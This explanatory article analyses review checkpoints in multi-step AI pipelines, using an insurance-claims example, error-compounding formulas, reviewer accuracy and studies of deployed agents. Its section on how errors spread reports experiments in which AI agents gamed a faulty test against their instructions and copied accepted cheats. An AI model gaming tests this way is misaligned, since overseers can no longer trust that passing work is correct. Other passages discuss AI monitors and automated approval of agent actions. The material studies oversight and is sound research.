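# Human review checkpoints in multi-step AI pipelines: error reduction, cost, running time and observability

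## What a chained AI pipeline and a review checkpoint are

Many of the jobs that organisations give to artificial intelligence (AI) consist of several tasks in a row. To settle an insurance claim, for example, a system has to read the documents, find the relevant part of the policy, work out what the insurer owes and write to the customer. Each task is a *step*, and a *pipeline* is an ordered series of steps in which each uses the output of earlier ones. The AI is usually a large language model, a program that produces text in answer to written instructions, and it can make a mistake at any step. Later steps may then use the incorrect output. Organisations therefore add *review steps*, or checkpoints, where a person or a program examines an output and accepts it, corrects it or sends it back.

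Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026), a guide from the developer of the Claude models, calls the same arrangement a "sequential workflow". Each stage uses an agent, which is a model with tools for actions such as querying a database or sending a message. Dividing a job this way can raise accuracy because each agent handles only one task, but every stage has to wait for the one before it. Anthropic advises trying the whole job as a single request first and splitting it only if that proves unreliable.

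### The running example

The running example is an insurance-claims pipeline with five AI steps. A policyholder's kitchen pipe has burst, the repair invoice is $2,400, and the policy has a deductible (the part of a loss the customer pays) of $300.

| Step | Correct output | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract facts | Invoice total of $2,400 | Reads the total as $4,200 |
| 2. Match the policy clause | Clause on sudden water damage | Picks the clause on slow leaks, which excludes cover |
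| 3. Calculate the amount | $2,100 | Leaves out the deductible |
| 4. Draft the letter | Letter announcing $2,100 | Letter gives the wrong reason for the deduction |
| 5. Issue the payment | Order for $2,100 to the customer | Order names the plumber's account |

Each step takes 30 seconds and, if its input is correct, produces a correct output 95% of the time. A human review takes 4 minutes, costs $4 and catches 80% of errors. In the simplest version of the example, the reviewer fixes every error she catches and never rejects a correct output.

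These figures are illustrative round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Real reviewers' detection rates (the share of wrong outputs they recognise as wrong) vary a good deal between settings. If the steps fail independently, a claim has about a 77% chance (0.95^5) of going through all five steps without a mistake.

Suppose the model misreads the invoice as $4,200. The clause is still the right one, and the calculation correctly subtracts $300 to give $3,900, which goes into both the letter and the payment order. Four of the five steps have worked properly on what they received, but the insurer overpays by $1,800. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses terms from the engineering of dependable computers that fit this case. The misreading is the fault, the wrong figure in the file is the error, and the overpayment is the failure, because it is the point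 at which the service delivers a wrong result to the outside world. An error that passes review and reaches a later step or the outside world is an *escaped error*.

In July 2025, the German insurer Allianz launched a similar system in Australia to handle claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in power cuts. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents. A planner starts the work and a second agent monitors data security. Others check the policy's coverage, confirm the weather event, look for fraud and set the payout. An audit agent then writes up the decisions for a human, who decides on the payment.

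### End review and escalation

Allianz's Australian system has an *end review*, which is a single review of the final output, with no review of the earlier steps. In the running example, the end review comes after the payment order is complete but before the bank carries it out, so the reviewer can still stop the payment.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this arrangement, using the example of a data scientist whose work has five steps. Three of them (fetching data, building the analysis, drafting the report) go to an AI as a single chain, and the human verifies only the report. The model assumes that this verification takes the same effort however many AI steps come before it, so adding a step to the chain saves a check, and the only downside is a lower chance that the result is right. That assumption is probably too generous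 for claims work. A handler who sees only the letter has no reason to doubt $3,900. She has to open the invoice to catch the error, and a longer chain leaves her more documents to open.

*Escalation* means sending a case to a human because a rule or a score marks it as risky. The same insurer uses it for pet insurance in Germany. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, software reads the customer's invoice, AI models compare fields such as the date and policy number with the policy data, and cases in which the system is uncertain go to human experts. In 2025, 49.7% of these claims were processed fully automatically. Escalation greatly reduces the amount of human review, but it can catch only errors in the cases it flags. If the insurer in the running example escalated only payouts above $4,000, no human would see the mistaken $3,900 payout.

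### People, models and fixed tests

A *fixed test* is a program that applies the same rule every time, such as checking that a date has a valid format or that the invoice total less the deductible equals the payout. It is fast and costs almost nothing, but it finds only errors that someone has written a rule to catch. The arithmetic test accepts the $3,900 payout because $4,200 minus $300 is $3,900.

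An AI model can also act as the reviewer, which practitioners call "LLM-as-a-judge". It can read the invoice beside the letter, notice that the totals differ, and judge matters that no formula covers, such as whether the letter explains the deductible clearly. It can also be wrong, possibly about the same things as the model it checks. A human reviewer can ring the plumber, recognise when a customer's odd story is honest, and answer for the decision, but is by far the slowest and most expensive of the three.

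Guidance for builders favours the simplest reviewer that can do the job. Anthropic recommends an AI evaluator where the criteria are clear and measurable, and a deterministic tool, meaning a fixed test, wherever one exists. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) similarly assigns each kind of software fault to the simplest mechanism that can check it. Under that rule, a fixed test checks the date format, and the claims handler spends her four minutes on questions that only she can settle.

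### What a reviewer can do about a fault

A reviewer who finds the misread invoice has three basic options. She can correct the output herself by typing in $2,400. She can order a retry of the step, with a note about what was wrong. Or she can stop the run, so that no letter or payment goes out until a person has dealt with the claim.

Correction takes the least work of these options at the first step. By the end of the pipeline, however, the calculation, the letter and the payment order all contain the wrong figure, and a person or a machine has to redo them. This is called *rework*. Retries need a limit because an AI evaluator can keep finding small faults long after quality has stopped improving. Anthropic advises builders to fix a maximum number of rounds in advance.

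Software for building agents offers much the same choices. The *human in the loop* documentation for LangChain, a widely used toolkit, describes a pause before an agent acts, when a person can approve the action, edit it, reject it with feedback, or answer a question the agent has asked. The builder decides which actions pause and can add a condition so that only some of them do. LangChain's "checkpointer" saves a run's state so that the run can resume after the pause, but it does not check the agent's work.

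A review prevents errors only if a rejection changes what the system can do next. Jarmak calls this kind of review an effective gate and distinguishes it from an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the system carries on. For example, a review is advisory if a claims handler ticks "amount looks wrong" in a log that nobody reads before the payment goes out. The approval mechanism in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* is an effective gate, because when the model tries to cancel a customer's order, the run halts until a person approves or rejects the cancellation.

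By the time someone finds a fault, it may be too late for any of these remedies. Restoring the pipeline to an earlier state does not bring back money that the bank has already transferred, so Wang and colleagues list compensation, an action that offsets the damage, separately from retrying or rolling back.

### How deployed systems use human review

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on current practice. It combines interviews with the teams behind 20 agent systems and an online survey of people who build agents, with data collected between April and November 2025. The survey received 306 valid responses. The main results use the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot with real users, though every question was optional and many respondents skipped some.

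Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said that their system runs at most ten steps before it needs human input, and 47% said at most four. These steps are smaller than those of the claims pipeline. Each is a single action by the agent, and extracting the facts from one claim might take several. The question was also about *user input*, which may be an instruction or a missing document as well as a review. The figures therefore show that deployed agents often need human input, but they are weaker evidence of how often anyone checks the output.

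The study also asked respondents to select every method that gave them confidence in their system's output. Of the 31 who answered, 74% selected at least one human method, a category that included expert review and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. In the same question, 52% selected using an AI model as a judge and 42% selected rule-based tests. The study's other headline finding, that 74% of systems depend primarily on human evaluation, overstates this result, because respondents could select several methods and their answers don't show which one they relied on most. With so few answers, the 74% has a sampling error of roughly 15 percentage points either way.

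The interviews support the broader claim better than the percentage does. All the interviewed teams that used an AI judge combined it with human review. In two cases, including an insurance workflow, the judge scored its confidence in each response, and experts checked the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Sixteen of the 20 systems followed a sequence of steps that people had set in advance. The insurance agent, for example, always looked up coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. Pan and colleagues connect the reliance on people to the lack of quick tests in such work. A programmer can find out within minutes whether an agent's code runs, while an error in an insurance case may show up only later, as a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient.

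The researchers recruited respondents largely through their professional networks and events for agent builders, and they warn against treating the study's percentages as fixed rates of prevalence. Practice has also changed since then. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls (single actions by an agent, such as running a command) made through the company's public interface. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, though a Claude model made that classification and almost half the calls came from software engineering. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new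 users, so part of their oversight had shifted from approving each action to watching and intervening.

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code on most individual and team plans, so that it reviews each action in place of the user (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for manual approval. A claims department need not follow the same path, because coding has the best fixed tests and the most experienced users. But the change means that at least one widely used agent no longer asks a person by default, as was usual in the period the 2025 survey describes.

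### Four quantities at stake

Decisions about review affect four quantities. *Success probability* is the chance that a run's final output contains no errors. *Cost* includes reviewers' pay, computing and rework. *Running time*, or latency, is the time from the start of a run to its accepted result, including any wait for a reviewer. *Observability* is how well someone can tell from a run's records what happened at each step and where an error entered.

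A fixed test can catch a malformed date at almost no cost, but human review usually adds both expense and delay. In the running example, the five AI steps take two and a half minutes. One review at the end raises the success probability but adds $4 and 4 minutes. A review after every step would add $20 and 20 minutes, eight times as long as the AI's own work. Other claims would also wait longer, because reviewers have limited time. In *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of this problem, a reviewer who spends longer on a draft is less likely to let an error through, but each extra minute brings the team closer to capacity and lengthens the wait for all other work. The paper finds that drafts below a certain level of risk are not worth checking at all.

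Replacing the person with an AI reviewer shortens the wait but adds computing, and each retry adds more. For automatic checks, OpenAI advises builders to make the agent wait for the check when starting work would be costly or risky, and to run the two at the same time when speed matters more than some wasted effort. A reviewer who stops every doubtful claim prevents wrong payments but also delays correct ones. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. Each false alarm takes time and money without removing any error.

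Observability can conflict with error reduction, cost and running time. An end review that finds the $3,900 figure wrong shows only that the claim contains an error. A review after each step would have traced the error to the reading of the invoice, but at five times the cost. A handler who overwrites the wrong total and moves on fixes this claim quickly and cheaply, but unless the system logs her change, nobody will learn that the extraction step misreads invoices.

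## How errors combine along a chain and what a review changes

A claim passes through the pipeline without a mistake only if every step gets it right. The first step does so 95% of the time. Of the claims it reads correctly, 95% also receive the right policy clause, so about 90% (0.95 × 0.95) are still correct after two steps, and every further step multiplies that share by 0.95 again. If step *k* is right with probability *p*ₖ whenever all the steps before it were right, a pipeline with *n* steps has the success probability

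*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ,

or *p*ⁿ when all the steps are equally reliable. This is the *product rule*. The chance of success falls to one half at ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps, which is about 13.5 steps when *p* is 95%.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Chance falls to half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 6.6 steps |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13.5 steps |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 69 steps |
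| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 693 steps |

Real steps are not equally reliable, and one weak step can do as much damage as several mediocre ones. Four steps at 99% and one at 80% give a 77% chance of success, about the same as five steps at 95%. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, in which a step that is right with probability *p* adds −ln *p*. A 95% step adds 0.05 and an 80% step adds 0.22. *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this quantity as a penalty in software that decides how finely to divide a job among agents. Narrower steps are each more reliable, but each extra step can also fail. Replacing one 95% step with two smaller ones improves reliability only if each of the two is right more than about 97.5% of the time.

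The product rule does not require independent steps, though people usually state it that way. Each *p*ₖ is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps were right, so the product stays exact even if one mistake makes the next one likelier, because a claim that already contains an error has failed anyway. The rule can still give the wrong figure if a later step repairs an earlier error, if the 95% comes from a short test and does not hold deep inside a long run, or if claims differ in difficulty. Suppose half the claims are simple, with 99% success per step, and half are complicated, with 90%. The average step succeeds 94.5% of the time, which would give 57% over ten steps, but the true figure is 63% because the failures cluster in the complicated half.

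### Evidence from long agent runs

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the product rule to time. It uses data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, on how often agents completed 170 tasks, most of them technical, and how long people needed for the same work. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the results reasonably well. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its success rate should be 80% at about a third of that length and 99% at about a seventieth, which is less than a minute for an agent with a half-life of an hour. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, were 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, or about a quarter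 of the half-life.

In 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to such data, which lets the failure rate rise or fall as a task goes on, and found that the rate fell for every model. Ord accepted the correction. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data cannot support this reading either, because a curve of success against task length mixes easy tasks with hard ones. With the two kinds of claim above, 5.5% of claims fail at the first step, but only 3.5% of the surviving claims fail at the eleventh, because most of the complicated ones have already failed. The failure rate seems to fall even though no individual claim has become less likely to fail. Curves like Hamilton's are equally compatible with a constant or even a rising failure rate within each task.

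To find out what happens inside a task, Zhao built chains of simple arithmetic in which a program can check every step. Each step multiplies the previous number by one figure from a list and adds another. An open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths, 24 and 48 steps. The 24-step version was identical to the first half of the 48-step version. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when they were the first half of the longer one. The failure rate also rose within the longer runs. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on its first 48 steps when the task had 96.

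Most of the loss on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of figures in the prompt, and very little from the request for more answers. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the loss. These are small models and an artificial task, but the result suggests that if a builder measures the extraction step's 95% on two-page test claims, that figure may be too high for a claim with a forty-page file.

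Evidence from more realistic work is mixed. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 tasks, for a total of 23,392 runs. Average success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52% on tasks of two hours or more. They conclude that reliability falls faster than the product rule implies. Qwen3 30B, for example, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the rule predicts 33% success on tasks with four times as many steps (0.758⁴), but the model achieved 22%. Mistral Nemo fell even further short of the same kind of forecast.

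The results for the other models do not support this. By the same fourth-power calculation, eight of the ten models did at least as well on long tasks as the product rule predicts. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model succeeded on 63% of long tasks, while the rule predicts about 30%. The factor of four is only a rough guess at how many times more steps the long tasks need.

The kind of work made a larger difference. Scores that gave credit for partly finished tasks fell from 0.90 on the shortest software engineering tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Claims handling is closer to document processing, so an insurer would do better to count steps than minutes.

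### Where errors enter and whether later steps repair them

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that the error that caused the failure usually occurred early. In the larger of their two collections of runs, the median error occurred 18% of the way through. If each of 20 steps had the same 5% chance of failure, the typical first error would occur at about step 8, or 40% of the way through, so early steps such as planning and reading the task seem to be riskier than the rest. The wrong output typically appeared two thirds of a run after the error.

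In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but an agent acted on the contradiction in only seven. When agents responded to a problem, they usually changed the plan but kept the wrong belief behind it, and no response fully removed the error. The study covers only failed runs, so it could not have included a successful repair. A Claude model annotated the runs, with no human check beyond a comparison with existing labels.

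*MASIF* (2026) also includes successful runs, and its results are less bleak. Agents corrected 20.3% of intermediate errors themselves, in the same turn or the next, and worked around another 14.3%. A coordinating agent stepped in for 9.8%. A different worker later in the chain compensated for only 1.4%, and 17.6% carried on unresolved. The 95% figure for a step already includes agents' self-correction. The product rule would fail if later steps corrected earlier steps' errors, but such corrections are rare.

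The information available to later steps may explain why they rarely repair an earlier error. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) put a deliberate error into the first stage of a four-stage pipeline for arithmetic word problems. When each later stage saw only the output of the stage before it, three of the four models kept between 23% and 37% of their normal accuracy. When all the later stages could also read the original problem, those three models kept about 70%. The benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced the words of the problem with blanks, so it came from the problem's content. On the main model, showing the problem to the second stage alone produced the whole gain. The fourth model did so badly even without the error that its results provide little evidence about repair.

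In the claims pipeline, this means giving the calculation step the invoice as well as the extracted total. A step that receives only "$4,200" cannot recover $2,400. The same experiment also supports Anthropic's advice to try a single request first, because with no error injected, the strict four-stage pipeline was less accurate than one direct request on three of the four models.

The product rule can be extended to include repair. If *s* is the share of claims that are correct before a step, and *r* is the chance that the step repairs a wrong one, the share that is correct afterwards is *s*·*p* + (1 − *s*)·*r*. With *p* at 95% and *r* at 10%, success after ten steps is 73% instead of 60%. It never falls below 67%, however long the chain, because at that level repairs balance new errors.

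An error can also disappear without anyone repairing it. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong figures at the start of a four-agent pipeline that writes financial reports. With no checks, 60.7% of them were still in the final report. The largest drop, from 92% to 66%, came when a writing agent turned the analysis into prose, a step that can leave numbers out. A claims pipeline can't lose a wrong amount owed this way, because the letter and the payment order both have to contain the amount.

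### How one error leads to others

When one error causes others, the chance of a flawless run does not change, but a reviewer has more to correct and a retry is less likely to work. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes self-conditioning, in which a model that can see its own past mistakes in the conversation makes more of them. Telling the model to check itself did not fully solve the problem. Deleting older turns from the conversation helped considerably, but this works only when later steps do not need them. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models also showed the effect, but it disappeared when the models reasoned at length before answering.

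Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic. In *Contextual Drag*, they found that failed attempts in the prompt cut performance by 10–20% across 11 models and eight kinds of reasoning task, and that new answers tended to repeat the structure of the old mistakes. The effect persisted even when the model received outside feedback or correctly judged the attempt wrong. So when a reviewer orders a retry of the extraction step, it may be safer to send back her note and the invoice without the rejected draft.

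The effect is far stronger when agents can see which of the other agents' work has passed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could submit correct code anyway, report the test, or cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

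Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The acceptance itself was part of the cause. When lone agents saw no example but their instructions included a sentence saying that passing code would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that worked in teams and saw neither that sentence nor an example.

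Some agents still cheated after seeing cheats that had been rejected. Vaid added an AI reviewer, which rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Cheating also carried over to new problems. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, where no work carried an "accepted" label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

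Models differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages probably do not carry over to insurance, but the mechanism might. If the claims pipeline shows its agents earlier settled claims as examples, a payout that a reviewer wrongly approved becomes a precedent for later ones, and errors in separate claims are no longer independent.

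### The effect of one review on one step

A review can make an output better or worse, depending on four quantities: the detection rate *d*, the false-alarm rate *f*, the chance *c* that correcting a detected error works, and the chance *h* that a needless correction makes a correct output wrong.

An output that was right before the review, which happens with probability *p*, stays right unless the reviewer both rejects it and spoils it, so it survives with probability 1 − *f*·*h*. An output that was wrong becomes right only if she notices the error and fixes it, with probability *d*·*c*. Adding the two gives the success probability after the review:

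*p*′ = *p*(1 − *f*·*h*) + (1 − *p*)·*d*·*c*

In the running example, *d* is 0.8, *c* is 1 and *f* is 0, so a review raises a step's success probability from 95% to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 99%. Reviewing every step of a ten-step pipeline raises its success probability from 60% to 90%. Each review adds only four percentage points to a step's success probability, but that removes four fifths of the step's errors.

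Corrections often fail in practice. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, automatic checks between agents caught 266 of the planted figures and sent the next agent a note with the right value, but in 87 of those cases the agent did not use it. That makes *c* about 0.67. With the same *c* in the running example, review would raise accuracy to only 97.7% for each step and 79% for ten steps.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) provides counts for all four quantities. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite tried 100 olympiad mathematics problems and solved 52. Three AI models then reviewed the same solutions without access to the correct answers: Gemini itself, the mid-sized gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of the problems. Gemini revised each rejected solution once.

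| Reviewer | Detects errors (*d*) | Correction works (*c*) | False alarms (*f*) | False alarm spoils answer (*h*) | Right answers after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52 |
| Gemini itself | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | – | 52 |

Gemini caught the most errors when reviewing its own work, but its accuracy rose less than with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, because few of its corrections worked. It also rejected 18 of its 52 right answers. This did little damage only because it left 15 of them unchanged; the three it changed became wrong. If all 18 had become wrong, accuracy would have dropped to 43%, below the 52% with no review. The sample is small, and the gap between 58% with self-review and 64% with gpt-oss-20b could be chance, though the gain from 52% to 64% almost certainly is not.

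### When a review does harm

A review improves a step only if it fixes more outputs than it spoils, which means (1 − *p*)·*d*·*c* must be larger than *p*·*f*·*h*. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) expresses the break-even condition as a ratio, so that the correction rate *d*·*c* must be more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times the corruption rate *f*·*h*. That factor is 3 when the step is right 75% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. It rises because a more accurate step leaves fewer errors to fix and more right outputs to spoil.

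A reviewer who fixes 60% of errors and spoils 1% of right outputs makes a step with *p* = 0.99 slightly worse. After her review, the step is right with probability 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.9861. Her correction rate is 60 times her corruption rate, but the ratio would have to exceed 99 to improve this step. With such a review after each of ten steps, the pipeline's success probability drops from 90% to 87%. The same reviewer raises a 95% step to 97%. Her break-even point is *d*·*c* / (*d*·*c* + *f*·*h*), or 98.4%, so she improves only steps below that level and makes those above it worse.

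Published results show accuracy both rising and falling after a second pass. Reitich gave one model another model's worked solution and had it solve the same 500 arithmetic problems again. The same formula applies, although this is not quite a review. When the stronger model, Llama 3.2, received solutions from the weaker Mistral, it corrected 32 answers and spoiled 114, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 answers and spoiled 10, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. Reitich also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems and fell from 191 right to 183. GPT-4 could have corrected at most nine answers, and it must have spoiled at least eight.

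Newer models still introduce errors as well as correct them when they review their own answers. In *SIRIS* (2026), models judged whether a flaw in a computer simulation invalidated a recommendation based on it, then reviewed their verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 errors and introduced 10, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, so its accuracy barely changed. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that the problem is most relevant to reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly, because they have so few wrong answers to fix that even a low rate of making correct answers wrong can cancel out a much higher rate of correcting wrong ones.

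Repeating the same review moves accuracy towards the break-even point, whether it starts above or below it. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives this by applying the formula to the result of each previous round. With the reviewer above, the accuracy of a 95% step would rise towards 98.4%, and that of a 99% step would fall towards it. In tests on eight models from 2024 or earlier, accuracy over five rounds closely followed the curve calculated from a single round. The effect of combining *different* reviewers depends on whether they miss the same errors.

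The formula also shows that, on a step that is already very reliable, lowering *h* makes a review safer just as well as lowering *f* does. If a claims handler who doubts a total has to check it against the invoice before changing it, most of her false alarms will take a few minutes and leave the correct total in place.

### Retrying until a reviewer accepts

Instead of correcting the output, a reviewer can send it back and have the step run again, up to a limit of *B* attempts. Suppose first that the check is perfect, as a complete set of rules for date formats might be. The step then fails only if all *B* attempts are wrong. If the attempts are independent, that happens with probability (1 − *p*)^B, so the chance of ending with a right output is

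1 − (1 − *p*)^B.

A step with a 95% success rate reaches 99.75% with two attempts. A step with a 60% success rate reaches 84% with two attempts and 94% with three. Yang and colleagues get the same kind of formula when a perfect checker keeps every right answer, and accuracy in their experiments rose towards 100%.

However, attempts by one model at the same task are seldom independent. If the total on an invoice is smudged, the model may misread it the same way every time. If three in every hundred invoices are like this, retries cannot raise the step's success rate above 97%. METR's data suggest that such repetition is common. In an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, cited by Zhao, repeated runs by the same agent on the same task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

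Most checks are also imperfect, so an accepted output may still be wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the share of accepted outputs that are right. The check accepts a right output with probability 1 − *f* and a wrong one with probability 1 − *d*. Therefore

P(right, given accepted) = *p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)].

*Argus* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for long research and programming projects, uses the same equation to define what its reviewer agent contributes. Accepted work is more reliable than unreviewed work whenever the reviewer is more likely to accept a correct output than a wrong one. The size of the gain depends heavily on *p*. The table below assumes that attempts are independent and that the check catches 80% of errors and rejects 10% of correct outputs.

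| Right on each attempt (*p*) | Perfect check: right within three attempts | Imperfect check: share of accepted outputs that are right | Imperfect check: right and accepted within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.99% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| 60% | 93.6% | 87.1% | 82.3% |
| 20% | 48.8% | 52.9% | 37.7% |

More attempts raise the chance that the check accepts something, but they do not change the share of accepted outputs that are right, because every attempt has to pass the same check. With a step that is right 60% of the time, about one accepted output in eight is wrong, however many attempts are made. With a step that is right 20% of the time, nearly half of the accepted outputs are wrong, so the reviewer's approval is weak evidence that an output is right. Only a better step or a better check improves these figures.

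When an error recurs on every attempt, each retry gives it another chance to get past the reviewer. If the model always misreads the smudged invoice and the reviewer judges each attempt afresh, she has a 20% chance of missing the error each time. After three attempts, the chance that she has let it through is 49%. Sending the claim to a person after one or two rejections limits both this risk and the cost of retries.

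In *Argus*, agents worked on 731 programming tasks from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark. An independent reviewer agent checked 466 of them, and the agent that had done the work reviewed the other 265 itself. The reviewer withheld approval on 43 tasks, and 34 of these later passed the benchmark's official tests. Some of the 34 may have been right already when the reviewer objected, so counting them all as repairs could overstate what the extra work achieved. The system solved about 78% of the tasks, so about 160 failed the official tests. Even if all 43 disputed tasks and the 35 that the system declared blocked were among the failures, the system must have accepted roughly 80 wrong solutions as complete.

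## How often reviewers catch errors

The running example assumes that a reviewer catches 80% of errors. Reviewing each of the five steps then raises the pipeline's success probability from 77% to 95%. Measured detection rates are often far lower. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) found that programmers overseeing a coding agent resolved 39% of its hidden defects. At that rate, the pipeline would succeed only 86% of the time. In a study by Anthropic, paid testers stopped 14% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the five reviews would add about three percentage points, bringing the success probability to 80%, and would cost $20 and take 20 minutes per claim.

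### Why people miss a machine's errors

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the available evidence contradicts it, can make people perform worse than they would on their own. In the experiment reported in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants judged medical images, then saw an AI's output and could change their decisions. The researchers checked the decisions on 27 unambiguous images against an independent standard from radiologists. After seeing the AI's output, participants corrected 61 wrong decisions and abandoned 40 right ones.

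People can also drift towards a suggestion when no answer is clearly wrong, which psychologists call *anchoring*. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment (one with hypotheses fixed in advance) in which 410 crowdworkers assigned themes such as vaccine hesitancy to excerpts from community conversations. Some saw only the text. Others also saw labels from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, and their labels shifted strongly towards those suggestions. They did not work faster, which may be partly because they had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. In the main experiment, they also felt more confident. The task has no single correct answer, so the shift doesn't measure errors, but it does mean that a reviewer's agreement with an AI is partly an effect of having seen its answer.

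The strength of the bias varies from person to person. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected an AI's labels on tables of emissions data. Those who liked AI less were more accurate, because they left fewer of its mistakes uncorrected. But this comparison covers a minority of the participants, because more than half skipped the survey about attitudes.

Rare errors create a different problem, *falling vigilance*. People watching for a rare event tend to notice it less over time. Researchers in aviation and nuclear power studied this long before language models existed. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as machines do more, which leaves them less prepared when a machine fails. A related problem in medicine is alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop paying attention to warnings because they see too many.

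*Habitual approval* is the review failure that agent builders see most often. Claude Code used to require the user's approval before running most commands, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic reported a rate of 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off entirely.

A high approval rate is not proof of carelessness, though. If outputs are right with probability *p*, a reviewer with detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f* rejects a share

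(1 − *p*)·*d* + *p*·*f*

of everything she sees. The reviewer in the running example, who is good at her job, rejects 4% (0.05 × 0.8) and approves 96%. To tell her apart from someone who clicks "approve" without reading, one has to know which outputs were wrong.

### Two experiments with known errors

Anthropic's study of Claude Code changed the text of one permission prompt partway through each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The AI classifier behind Claude Code's automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

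The study provides only limited evidence about claims handlers. The testers worked in a practice environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of their own. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default. Still, even a large correction to 13.6% would leave it well below 80%.

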